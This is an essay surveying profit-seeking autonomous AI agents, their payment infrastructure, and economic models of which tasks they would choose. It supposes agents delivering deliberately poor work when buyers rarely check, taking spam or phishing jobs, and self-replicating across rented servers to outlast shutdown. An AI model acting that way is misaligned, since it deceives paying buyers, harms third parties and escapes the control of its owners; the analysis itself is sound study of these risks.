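# What tasks will profit-seeking autonomous agents choose to pursue?

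## Software agents that earn their own income

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it browse the web, write and run programs, send messages and buy services. It can take many such steps in pursuit of a goal. Most agents do work that a person chooses and pays for, but some developers have given an agent its own money and the task of making more. An AI system that chooses its own actions is a profit-seeking agent if its owner tells it to increase its revenue minus its costs, its developer trains it to do so, or competition selects it for doing so.

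Discussion of such agents often conflates several arrangements that put different pressures on them. In the simplest, an owner tells an agent to make money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes recent systems such as Manus and OpenClaw as needing only a broad instruction like "make money" and then working out the procedure themselves. The owner supplies the accounts and pays for the computing, so the agent can run at a loss for as long as the owner tolerates it. The owner can also switch the agent off or rule out some kinds of income.

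A self-funding agent is a profit-seeking agent whose revenue covers its own running costs. It may keep working after its owner loses interest and stops paying for it, but only while it earns enough to cover those costs.

Selection can produce profit-seeking agents even if nobody instructs them to maximise profit. Suppose that many agents run side by side, that those which fail to cover their costs shut down, and that the rest receive more money or are copied. The survivors will be the agents whose habits happened to be profitable. Spore.fun, an early experiment of this sort, lets agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets reproduce and compete in a shared environment. An instruction to turn down harmful work may well restrain an agent that follows its owner, but under selection it could put the agents that obey it out of business.

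### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human involvement. They sort agents into four levels of independence.

At Level 1 an agent uses tools, but a human sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs on a particular host or through an account in someone's name, so the host can shut it down however much money it has. At Level 3 the agent rents new servers and starts copies of itself on them, and some copies will keep running as long as new ones appear faster than anyone takes them down. At Level 4 the agent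 also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, testing each change before adopting it.

Self-funding begins at Level 2, and Qu and colleagues give the threshold as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes. The right side contains the costs for the same period: inference (running the language model), external tools, cloud computing and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failures and repeated attempts. Because the condition uses an average, an agent can lose money in most weeks and still satisfy it through an occasional large gain, if its reserves last until then.

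Qu and colleagues cite a report from the developer MiniMax that an agent running on its M2.5 model costs roughly a dollar an hour to operate, or $168 for a week without pause. They also cite Luis Benavides, who reported an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week, or some ten cents a post. The figures come from different systems, but an agent with both this operating cost and this income would have about $32 left for all other costs.

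In April 2026 Qu and colleagues thought that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed, and they identified several gaps. There was little evidence that agents could earn steadily from realistic work. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of freelance projects, the best agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time, though models have improved a great deal since. Researchers also lacked tests that measure revenue and cost together, so an agent could pass a benchmark while spending more on a task than the task would pay. Small early errors built up over long jobs, and agents that revised their own instructions or memory sometimes lost abilities. Qu and colleagues argue that costs need not always exceed income, because an agent can rely on one narrow line of work and does not have to be profitable all the time. That argument is sound as far as it goes, so it is important to track which work agents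 choose.

### How an agent holds and spends money

Banks want to know which person or company they are dealing with, and a software agent is not a person or a company. Cryptocurrency wallets avoid this problem because whoever holds the secret key controls the funds, and software can hold a key. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer loads the wallet with a stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady price. The most common choice is the dollar token USDC. The agent then pays for data, computing or help from a stronger model without asking anyone to approve each purchase. Customers can pay into the same wallet, and some sellers of model access and cloud computing accept cryptocurrency, so the agent can use its earnings to pay its running costs.

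The most widely used protocol for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It uses the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long been dormant. An agent requests a resource, and the server responds with the code and a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that sum and repeats the request. An intermediary called the facilitator then checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas.

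Payments of this kind are mostly tiny. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes agents' purchases of ordinary consumer size, which existing card systems can handle, from payments between programs, which are often well under a dollar and uneconomical to make by card. The card fee on a purchase of a few cents can exceed the price of the service.

### How much agent commerce exists

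In October 2026, the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis reported about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain incubated by Coinbase, by the end of September, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, took the 138.5 million figure as a sign of rapid growth in payments by AI agents. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents.

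TRM Labs, another blockchain analytics company, had reached a much more sceptical view a month earlier. In the company's *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted even more payments, 198.9 million, worth a total of $52.7 million, across the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains, but concluded that most of that value did not come from agents.

The companies disagree mainly about what makes a payment "agentic". Chainalysis classifies payments by the protocol they use. It chose to study x402 because Coinbase built it for commerce between agents. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, Chainalysis applied the word to x402 transactions in general in its earlier 2026 analysis. Yet in that analysis it also traced much of the first surge to PING, a speculative token that people obtained by sending small x402 payments, and noted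 that many wallets begin by sending test payments to themselves.

TRM Labs identifies agents by their behaviour, since any script can follow the x402 steps and leave the same trace as an agent. Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers, which left $25.62 million. He then applied two tests to the remaining payers. The permissive test accepted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required that this pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or have bought from more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.62 million passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge estimates that the agents currently spend only $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

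Even the higher percentage may be too low. Hodge assumes that a true agent shops around and so pays varying prices, but he concedes that this would miss an agent that repeatedly buys one service. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that an agent calling a metered service at a tenth of a cent per call will legitimately make many identical payments.

Ling and colleagues examined whether x402 payments reach anyone outside the payer's own circle. Their data covered 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They classed 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or because the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Three wallets that paid themselves in November 2025 produced 27 million payments, nearly a fifth of the total number. A further 63.8% passed between wallets that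 the researchers could link, usually through a common source of funds. In the largest such group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, the wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and the hub sent 98% of what it received back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call these linked payments fake, since a company that manages wallets for many customers might leave a similar trail. They estimate that independent trade was worth between $187,861, the amount that demonstrably reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million.

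The lower figure is close to Hodge's strict estimate, but the two measure different things, because an agent can pay its own operator and an ordinary script can pay a stranger. These results also seem to weaken some of Chainalysis's other evidence. By its measure, the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, which Grigera Naón reports as one of the signs that automated buying is becoming routine. But wallets that one operator fills and triggers by script would spend just as quickly.

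Operators can make millions of payments to themselves at almost no cost because facilitators cover the gas. Ling and colleagues describe this activity as "reward-linked" and estimate that reproducing the entire payment count would take about $355,583 in gas, all paid by the facilitators. The number of payments is therefore a poor guide to how much agents buy.

Some sellers on the x402 payment protocol may be agents and others are plainly companies, but few of either earn much. In June 2026, Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services listed 25,163 offers on Base, which directed payment to only 811 recipients. Of the 624 recipients that had ever received anything, the median had taken in $3.96. Two operators had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates and had earned about $2,234 between them. Agents can also earn through freelance sites, advertising programmes or an owner's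 bank account, where no public ledger shows the income, so the x402 data cannot show how much agents earn overall.

### Being paid and being useful

The break-even condition does not include the usefulness of the work. R is what the agent receives from payers, which may be more or less than the work is worth to them, and the condition counts only the costs that the agent itself must pay.

How much the price of a good can differ from its value depends on what the buyer can judge. Buyers can judge the quality of a search good, such as a stock photograph with a preview, before paying. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. With a credence good, they cannot judge the quality, or whether they needed it, even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a gearbox repair may never learn whether the repair was necessary. Economists have built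 a theory of seller fraud on such cases.

Verification cost is what a payer must spend to find out whether work is good. It can be low for a program that either passes or fails its tests, and high for a market forecast or a legal opinion. Whether a buyer checks the work depends on how this cost compares with the price. A buyer who pays two cents for an answer that would cost fifty cents to check will usually not check it. This must be common on x402, where most payments are below ten cents and no person reviews them.

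An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. If a client pays an agent to send a million unwanted messages, the client may be satisfied, but the messages harm the recipients in a way that the agent's accounts don't record. Better checking by the client would not reduce that harm.

Qu and colleagues see reasons to expect that seeking income could lead agents to both useful and harmful work. Agents could complete online tasks faster and with less coordination effort, which would benefit whoever commissions them. But an agent that adjusts its behaviour to whatever brings in revenue may also find that spam, phishing or other illicit trade pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. This second possibility is a forecast, since their examples are of language models in spam and phishing campaigns, not of a self-funding agent that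 turned to such work. Its likelihood depends on how much honest and dishonest work would each pay such an agent, after accounting for costs and the risk of being caught.

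## How a revenue-seeking agent would choose between tasks

The case for expecting profit-seeking agents to end up in worthless or harmful work has four premises:

1. An agent takes the activity with the highest expected revenue net of costs.
2. Pay follows what the payer can observe.
3. Passing inspection is cheaper than doing good work, most of all where checking is costly.
4. AI lowers the cost of producing work faster than the cost of checking it.

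Together they imply that the agent will drift towards work that is hard to check and has little value. This can happen without any ill will, simply because the agent compares expected incomes. Economists studied most of this reasoning long before language models could control money. Their results support parts of it but also give reasons to doubt the conclusion as it stands.

### Effort goes where the pay is

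In *Entrepreneurship*, Baumol (1990) made a similar assumption about people. He took entrepreneurs to be people with a talent for increasing their own wealth, power and prestige, and argued that every society has them, but that societies differ more in where these people put their effort. Productive enterprise, such as innovation, adds to what a society makes. Unproductive enterprise, such as a lawsuit to hold back a competitor, moves wealth to the winner without adding any. Destructive enterprise leaves the society with less, as private warfare did in early medieval Europe. Baumol argued that the relative payoffs, which he called the rules of the game, largely determine how entrepreneurs divide their effort among the three.

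Baumol's evidence is historical. A Roman of good family could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or political office, but not from commerce or industry, which were largely the work of freed slaves. Cicero, by reputation an honest governor, came home from Cilicia with 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits of office, more than three times the annual income he thought would support a life of luxury. Rome made little use of some of the technology it had. By the early fourteenth century, when industry paid better, 68 water mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris. Baumol concedes that such cases illustrate his hypothesis but do not prove it, since war, climate and the church also changed over the same centuries.

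He also observes that when the rules change, people better suited to the new rules may replace those who drop out, without anyone switching activities. Selection among competing agents could have the same effect.

Baumol advised governments to change the rewards because they have little power over what people want. This part of the analogy is weaker for AI agents, because a developer has some power over what an agent wants and can train it to refuse poor or harmful work at any price. The first premise describes an agent whose only goal is income, and actual agents will fit that description to different degrees.

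### Measured and unmeasured work

An employer can tie pay only to what it can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to raise her own rating.

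Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour on either is equally tiring. The worker will do both only if an extra hour earns the same on each. An extra hour on the unmeasured task earns nothing because the employer cannot see it, so even a small bonus for the measured task draws all the effort there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best of the contracts Holmstrom and Milgrom consider is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this result to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder hurrying for the bonus would have less time for careful work and helpful advice.

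However, the case for a fixed wage depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers enjoy working up to a point and, within that range, will divide their effort as the employer asks. An agent that values only profit has no such range, because every call to a language model costs it money, from the first one. On a fixed wage it would do the least that kept the wage coming, and on a bonus it would do only what the bonus measured, so the employer would not get the unmeasured part of the job under either contract. An agent trained to follow instructions conscientiously may behave more like the teachers in the model.

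A self-funding agent also resembles a contractor more than an employee. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that independent contractors should face strong incentives to produce, partly because they own their tools and goodwill and so bear the loss if they neglect them. In fast food, for example, a franchise owner hands over at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of an otherwise similar company-owned restaurant typically receives no incentive pay. An agent that lives on its earnings has the franchise owner's incentive to sell, but it may own nothing that neglect would damage. If it can open a new account for free, its old account's reputation is worth little to it.

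They recommend grouping easily measured tasks into one job and the remaining tasks into another, so that bonuses for the first kind do not distort work on the second. A buyer who followed this advice could give agents the measurable jobs and keep the others for salaried people. That would counter the predicted drift toward work that is hard to check, since agents would be offered less of it.

### The honesty condition

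How much checking would it take to make good work the better choice? Suppose that an agent has accepted a job at price P. Good work costs the agent H to produce, and poor work costs a smaller amount, C. With probability q the buyer discovers poor work before paying and withholds the price. Discovery may also cost the agent a further sum L, such as a deposit or future business. The expected profits are:

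Good work: P − H

Poor work: (1 − q)P − qL − C

Good work pays at least as well when P − H ≥ (1 − q)P − qL − C. Removing P from both sides and rearranging gives the honesty condition:

q ≥ (H − C) / (P + L)

The numerator is what the agent saves by doing the job badly, and the denominator is what it loses if the buyer finds out.

If a job pays $10, and good work costs the agent $4 while poor work costs $0.50, good work earns a profit of $6 and undetected poor work earns $9.50. If an agent caught doing poor work loses only the payment, the probability of detection, q, must be at least 3.5/10, or 0.35, for good work to be at least as profitable on average. If the agent would lose another $25, q need only be 3.5/35, or 0.10.

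The calculation assumes that the buyer never rejects good work by mistake. If the buyer rejects good work with probability f, q must exceed f by the same 0.35, because the agent compares the chances of rejection for good and poor work. If one good job in ten is wrongly rejected, for example, the buyer would have to catch 45% of poor work. An inspector who rejects work almost at random therefore gives the agent little incentive to do good work, even if the inspector rejects a lot of it.

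The condition also assumes that the agent has a fixed number of jobs and can afford to do each of them well. A self-funding agent might instead have many possible jobs and very little money. With $4, it could do one good job for $10 in revenue or eight poor ones for up to $80. If the only penalty for detected poor work is that it goes unpaid, buyers would have to reject seven in eight poor jobs before the good job brought in as much, so the threshold is 0.875 instead of 0.35. If the agent also lost $25 for each detected job, the threshold would fall to 0.25. The incentive to do poor work is therefore strongest for an agent that has little cash and access to a large market.

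An agent can also choose which jobs to take. Suppose two jobs have the prices and costs above, but the buyer catches poor work 90% of the time in the first and 5% in the second. In the first job, the agent's most profitable option is good work, which earns $6. In the second, poor work has an expected profit of $9. An agent that cares only about income will take the second job and do it badly, which is the drift that the four premises predict.

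This result depends on the gap between H and C, which better AI might close. If good work cost $1, poor work still cost $0.50 and the price stayed at $10, a detection probability of 0.05 would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Competition would probably lower the price too, offsetting part of the gain. At a price of $2.50, the threshold would be 0.20. Still, when doing a job well costs hardly more than doing it badly, an agent gains little by cheating, and the third premise fails.

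### When work becomes cheaper than checking it

Suppose AI divides the price and both production costs by ten, while a check still costs $2. The job now pays $1, good work costs $0.40 and poor work costs $0.05. If an agent caught doing poor work loses only its payment, the threshold is 0.35/1, so the buyer must still catch 35% of poor work. If each check is conclusive, the buyer can do this by checking 35% of jobs at random, at an average cost of $0.70 a job. This is 70% of the price, up from 7% before, and more than the $0.60 an honest agent earns from the job.

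A buyer who promises to check the work may not do it. If the only benefit of a check is the chance to withhold payment, it can never save more than the price of the job. A $2 check on a $10 job is worthwhile if the buyer believes that more than one job in five is poor, but on a $1 job it is never worthwhile. An agent that understands this has no reason to believe a threat to check the $1 job. A buyer who will rely on the work has more at stake than the price, and a marketplace with many customers could commit itself to random checks, so the problem is worst for small purchases by separate buyers.

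A penalty that stayed fixed as prices fell would have the opposite effect. If an agent still risked losing $25 over a one-dollar job, the threshold would fall to about 1.3%, and the average checking cost would fall to less than three cents. Bonds and liability rules would have to address how to collect $25 from an agent that may own only a few dollars.

It is less certain that checking will keep taking a lot of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that it will for complex scientific claims. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers with little extra work, but someone must still apply a better checking method to each paper. Deeper checks also take more work. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), the first checks catch obvious errors easily, and finding the rest requires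 steps such as repeating the calculation or consulting an expert. An agent that knows what the easy checks cover can do those parts of a task properly and put less effort into the rest.

But some checks, such as running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof, need no expert, and faster computing makes them cheaper too. AI systems can also check other kinds of work, though their reliability varies. The fourth premise is therefore true of only some kinds of work.

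*Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that AI pushes prices down most where output is standardised and buyers can review its quality cheaply. Many agents can supply such work and buyers can easily compare them, so profit margins should shrink. An honest agent would therefore have reason to look for work that fewer competitors can do or that buyers find harder to compare.

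### A model of unverified work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the economy around the difference between producing and checking. They give every task two costs. The cost to automate depends on the task's complexity, divided by the available computing power and knowledge, and so it falls as either of these grows. The cost to verify is:

c_H = w × t / S

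Here w is the wage of a human expert, t is the feedback latency (the time before the work's true quality becomes apparent), and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to fail, and whoever approved it remains exposed throughout. Experience helps an expert foresee the result, but it also raises the expert's wage, possibly by more than it speeds up the check.

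Automation is worthwhile if it costs less than human labour. Verification is affordable if it costs less than a budget B, the most anyone will pay for it. These two limits divide work into four zones. Work in the Safe Industrial Zone is cheap to automate and affordable to check. Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced outputs that people could judge in seconds. Work in the Runaway Risk Zone is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Work in the Human Artisan Zone is expensive to automate but affordable to check, and work in the Pure Tacit Zone is too expensive to automate or check.

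As computing grows, tasks leave the two zones of human work. Those that people can afford to check become safe industrial work, and the rest enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues expect the Runaway Risk Zone to grow, because automation removes the junior jobs where people gain the experience they need to check work. As people gain less experience, S shrinks and verification costs more.

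A firm can still gain from using agents whose work it does not check. Suppose that a check costs $2 and would prevent a 5% chance of a $100 loss, of which the firm would bear a tenth. The firm's own expected loss is $0.50, so it skips the check and saves $1.50. The expected loss to everyone is $5, so the check was worth making. In the model, the firm chooses B to minimise the sum of two amounts:

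K(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)A

K(B) is what the firm spends on checking, and A is the amount of agent labour it uses. s is the share of that labour the firm can verify, and it rises with B. τ measures how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is how much of the resulting harm the firm has to pay for. At the best budget, another dollar of checking saves one dollar of expected liability. If ℓ is zero, checking saves the firm nothing, so it spends as little on it as it can.

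Catalini and colleagues describe a firm that deploys agents, but the same calculation applies to an agent that chooses its own work. Such an agent may have even less to lose than the firm, since it can own little and may be able to return under a new name.

The model's pessimistic conclusion about checking comes largely from its assumptions. It assumes that human time and experience limit verification, while computing can grow without limit. The core version takes the expert's wage and the checking budget as given. Once a machine can measure the result of a check, as with a software test, the model counts that check as execution instead of verification, so the remaining checks are difficult by definition. Catalini and colleagues also assume that an AI checker tends to share the blind spots of the AI whose work it examines, and they represent this with a large penalty that they do not estimate.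 Their result shows what would happen if human checking could not keep up, but it is not evidence that human checking can't. They name better monitoring tools and simulated training for experts as ways to expand it.

### Buyers who stop paying

So far the buyer has kept paying regardless of what the agents delivered. But buyers who know they cannot recognise good work will offer less for it, or stop buying. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this can destroy a market completely.

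Akerlof's example is used cars. Suppose that their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, that each owner knows their car's quality and values the car at that amount, and that buyers value every car at one and a half times its quality. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners of cars worth more than p keep them. The cars on offer therefore range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2, and are worth three-quarters of p to a buyer on average. Nobody will pay p for that, whatever p is, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that dishonesty drives away.

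Agents selling unverifiable work could fare worse than car owners because, unlike them, agents can choose the quality of what they sell. If buyers understood that poor work always paid agents better, they would expect only poor work and offer nothing for it. Agents could not then recover even the $0.50 that poor work costs. The market would close before agents could profit from hard-to-check work, for the same reason that they were drawn to it.

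A market with both honest and dishonest sellers would shrink in stages. If buyers value good work at $15 and poor work at zero, they will pay at most $15 multiplied by the share of good work. When that share falls below 27%, the price no longer covers the $4 cost of good work, and honest sellers leave. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models a similar decline for work that draws on long human learning. Evaluators inspect work only while their ability to tell good from poor, multiplied by the difference in quality, exceeds the cost of inspecting. AI output that resembles skilled work reduces that ability. Once inspection stops, both kinds of work earn the same reward, so the producers with higher costs leave and average quality falls.

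Akerlof also described how sellers and governments prevent such collapses through guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. These arrangements favour sellers that have money, a reputation or a licence to lose. Hard-to-check work may therefore go mainly to established firms, including those that use AI, and anonymous agents may find few customers for it.

Buyers may take months to notice that poor work has entered a market, however, and in the meantime they pay prices based on honest sellers' past work. An agent with low set-up costs could profit during that period and then move to another market, leaving honest sellers with lower prices or no buyers.

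### Where poor work keeps its market

Poor work can provide a lasting income only if something keeps the payments coming after its quality falls. This can happen in at least three circumstances.

One is proxy payment, in which a measurable stand-in for value, such as a page view or a submitted answer, triggers the payment. The payer buys many such events and judges them by their average value. Suppose an advertiser values a real visitor at 15 cents and pays 10 cents for each visit. If a third of the visits are worthless, the advertiser still breaks even and may well continue. In general, a payer who values good items at V and pays P for every item can tolerate a worthless share of up to 1 − P/V. Above that share, the payer loses money and has the same reason to leave as Akerlof's car buyers. Agents can therefore earn money from worthless output as long as others supply enough good items.

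An agent can also profit from work that harms a third party. Suppose a client values a job at $5 and pays $3 for it, the agent spends $1 doing it, and the work does $8 of damage to other people. The client and the agent each gain $2, but the world as a whole loses $4. Neither a higher q nor a bad reputation would end the arrangement, because a satisfied client has reason to return. Baumol calls this destructive enterprise, and it continues until the injured people, or someone acting for them, can impose a cost on the agent or the client.

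Buyers may also misjudge the quality of work. A buyer who believes 80% of the work on offer is good will pay up to $12 for a job worth $15 if done well. If only 10% is good, the purchase is worth $1.50 on average. Experience corrects such errors when results appear quickly and the same people buy again, but only slowly when results take years or new customers keep replacing disappointed ones. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns by building up a hidden risk of ruin, and looks excellent until it fails. Buyers of credence goods may never learn of their mistake. Equal-markup pricing, under which a seller earns the same margin on every service, can remove one motive for deceiving them, though.

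These circumstances also explain why Catalini and colleagues expect unverified work to spread, even though Akerlof's reasoning suggests that buyers would abandon it. In their model, much of the damage falls on people outside the transaction, and the rest stays hidden until feedback arrives, so buyers have little reason to stop buying it in time.

A profit-seeking agent gains most from poor work where checking is costly and the payer is buying a proxy, passing the harm to someone else, or mistaken about the quality. This prediction is narrower than the one the four premises gave, because costly checking alone does not make an activity attractive to the agent. Informed buyers may pay little or nothing for the result.

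## Credence goods: services whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Buyers can stay mistaken about credence goods longer than about any other kind of good. Economists have worked out which kinds of cheating are profitable for sellers of these goods and which rules should stop the cheating.

Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods and gave repairs as a typical example. They noted that a mechanic usually both diagnoses and repairs a fault because it is easier to mend a transmission while it is open than to close it up and take the car elsewhere. The person who tells the owner how much work the car needs therefore earns more if it needs a lot. They also connected the form of fraud to how busy the seller is. A garage with idle mechanics has reason to do unnecessary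 repairs, while one with more customers than it can serve has reason to charge for repairs it never did.

Later models of such markets often reached contradictory results. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) reproduced most of these results with a single model. They found that much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about what buyers can observe and what courts can enforce.

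### Three kinds of fraud

Suppose a broken-down car needs either oil or a new engine. If the mechanic adds oil when the engine needs replacing, that is undertreatment. Replacing the engine when oil would have been enough is overtreatment. Adding oil and billing for a new engine is overcharging.

A car owner may not know which repair the car needed or which one it received. Drivers sometimes ask the mechanic for the old part as evidence that it was replaced, but an owner who cannot tell a worn part from a sound one still won't know whether the replacement was necessary. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017), in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*, point out that a patient may likewise not know whether an illness calls for a cheap drug infusion or an expensive one, and may be unable to tell the two apart.

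Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model has four combinations of need and treatment, and the customer is satisfied in all of them except undertreatment, which leaves the problem unfixed. If a car runs after a repair, its owner may have had the right repair or an unnecessary one.

A verifiability rule prevents overcharging by letting the buyer see which service the seller delivered. Under a liability rule, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, so it cannot undertreat. Neither rule forbids overtreatment, but a seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat, because billing for a new engine without fitting it costs less than fitting it.

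### The standard market in numbers

Experiments on credence goods often use the following market. Each buyer has either a large or a small problem, with equal chance, and does not know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The large treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A buyer who stays out gets 1.6, and a seller without customers gets nothing. Four sellers post whole-number prices for the two treatments, and a buyer who picks a seller must accept the treatment that seller recommends. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses this market to study language models and derives what happens if everyone cares only about their own income.

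With no rule, a seller gives every buyer the small treatment and charges the price of the large one. This solves half of the problems, so at price p a buyer expects:

½ × 10 − p = 5 − p

Staying out is worth 1.6 to the buyer, so the buyer will pay 3 but not 4. Competition brings the price down to 3, the lowest whole number at which a seller makes a profit. The seller earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the buyer expects 5 − 3 = 2. Buyers foresee the fraud but still trade, because a half chance of a solution at that price is better than staying out. If a solution were worth only 7, a buyer would expect 1.5 even at a price of 2, which just covers the seller's cost, and would stay out. The market would then close, as in Akerlof's model, although honest treatment sold at its average cost of 4 would have left the buyer with 3.

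Under a verifiability rule, the seller must charge the price of the treatment it supplies. The small treatment costs the seller 2 and the large one costs 6, and it will supply whichever has the higher margin, whatever the buyer needs. A seller that posts prices of 3 for the small treatment and 6 for the large one earns 1 on the small and nothing on the large, so it gives everyone the small treatment, and a buyer's expected gain is 5 − 3 = 2. A seller that posts 3 and 8 earns 1 on the small treatment and 2 on the large, so it gives everyone the large treatment, and each buyer gains 10 − 8 = 2.

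At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 on either treatment. Honesty costs it nothing, because a false diagnosis would not raise its profit. The buyer always gets a solution and pays 3 or 7 with equal chance, so the expected gain is:

10 − (½ × 3 + ½ × 7) = 5

Raising the price of the large treatment from 6 to 7 makes the buyer better off by 3, because the seller no longer gains by withholding it. A seller with unequal margins can offer a buyer at most 3 while still making a profit, by giving everyone the large treatment for 7. Buyers who understand this choose sellers with equal margins, and competition keeps the margin at 1.

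Under a liability rule without verifiability, the seller must solve the problem but can bill for either treatment. The seller uses the cheapest treatment that works and always bills for the large one, so buyers look only at that price. The seller's average cost is 4, and competition lowers the price to 5. The seller loses 1 on each large problem and gains 3 on each small one, for an average profit of 1. The buyer always gets a solution and keeps 10 − 5 = 5. The seller technically overcharges everyone with a small problem, but buyers expect to pay 5, so the bill works as a flat fee. Under either rule, the average total gain from a transaction is 6, compared with 3 without a rule.

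These results depend on the strong assumptions that sellers with equal margins will be honest, although they have no financial reason either to cheat or to be honest, and that buyers know sellers' costs and so can work out their margins. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a 2016 model by Hilger in which sellers have different costs and buyers cannot tell which seller has which costs. Full honesty then breaks down because one type of seller gains by posting the other's prices. Buyers may find an AI agent's costs particularly hard to estimate, since these depend on which model it runs and how many calls it makes.

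Equal margins may also fail to keep an agent honest if it is short of cash. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss work by Emons in which sellers have limited capacity, and honesty requires equal profit per unit of capacity. Cash could limit an agent in the same way. At prices of 3 and 7, an agent with 6 to spend and many customers waiting could make a profit of 3 on three small treatments or 1 on one large treatment, so it would undertreat. Prices of 3 and 9 would give it the same return per unit of money spent on either treatment.

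The flat fee would be vulnerable if buyers could cheaply leave after the diagnosis. A rival could then sell only the small treatment for less than 5 and attract everyone who needed it, leaving flat-fee sellers with the large problems, on which they lose money.

### What human sellers do

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran this market with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, with the values and costs given above, except that a seller without customers also received 1.6. The 16 versions of the experiment varied whether each rule applied, whether buyers could choose among sellers, and whether they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. The table gives the results for buyers who could not recognise sellers. Gains are what participants earned beyond the value of staying out, as a share of the most they could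 have earned.

| Matching | Rule | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Large problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller per buyer | None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| One seller per buyer | Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| One seller per buyer | Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Choice of seller | None | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Choice of seller | Verifiability | 88% | 34% | 53% |
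| Choice of seller | Liability | 99% | 92% | Ruled out |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicted. The theory predicted that verifiability would work equally well, but it made no significant difference when each buyer faced one seller, and it achieved only about a third of the possible gains when sellers competed. Competition lowered prices by about two units and increased trade, but it did not make sellers more honest without liability or verifiability.

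Verifiability failed partly because sellers rarely set the same margin on both treatments. When each buyer faced one seller, they did so in about 4% of cases. The most common prices, 6 and 8, would have split the gains evenly if sellers had been honest. But at these prices a seller made a profit of 4 on the small treatment and only 2 on the large one, so sellers earned more by undertreating.

Even sellers who earned the same profit on either treatment gave the large one to 40% of buyers who needed only the small one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some of these sellers disliked earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who gives the small treatment for a small problem earns 2 and the buyer gains 6. If the seller gives the large treatment instead, the seller still earns 2 but the buyer gains only 2. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, fewer than a quarter of sellers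 in a later test behaved as the standard assumption of self-interest predicts.

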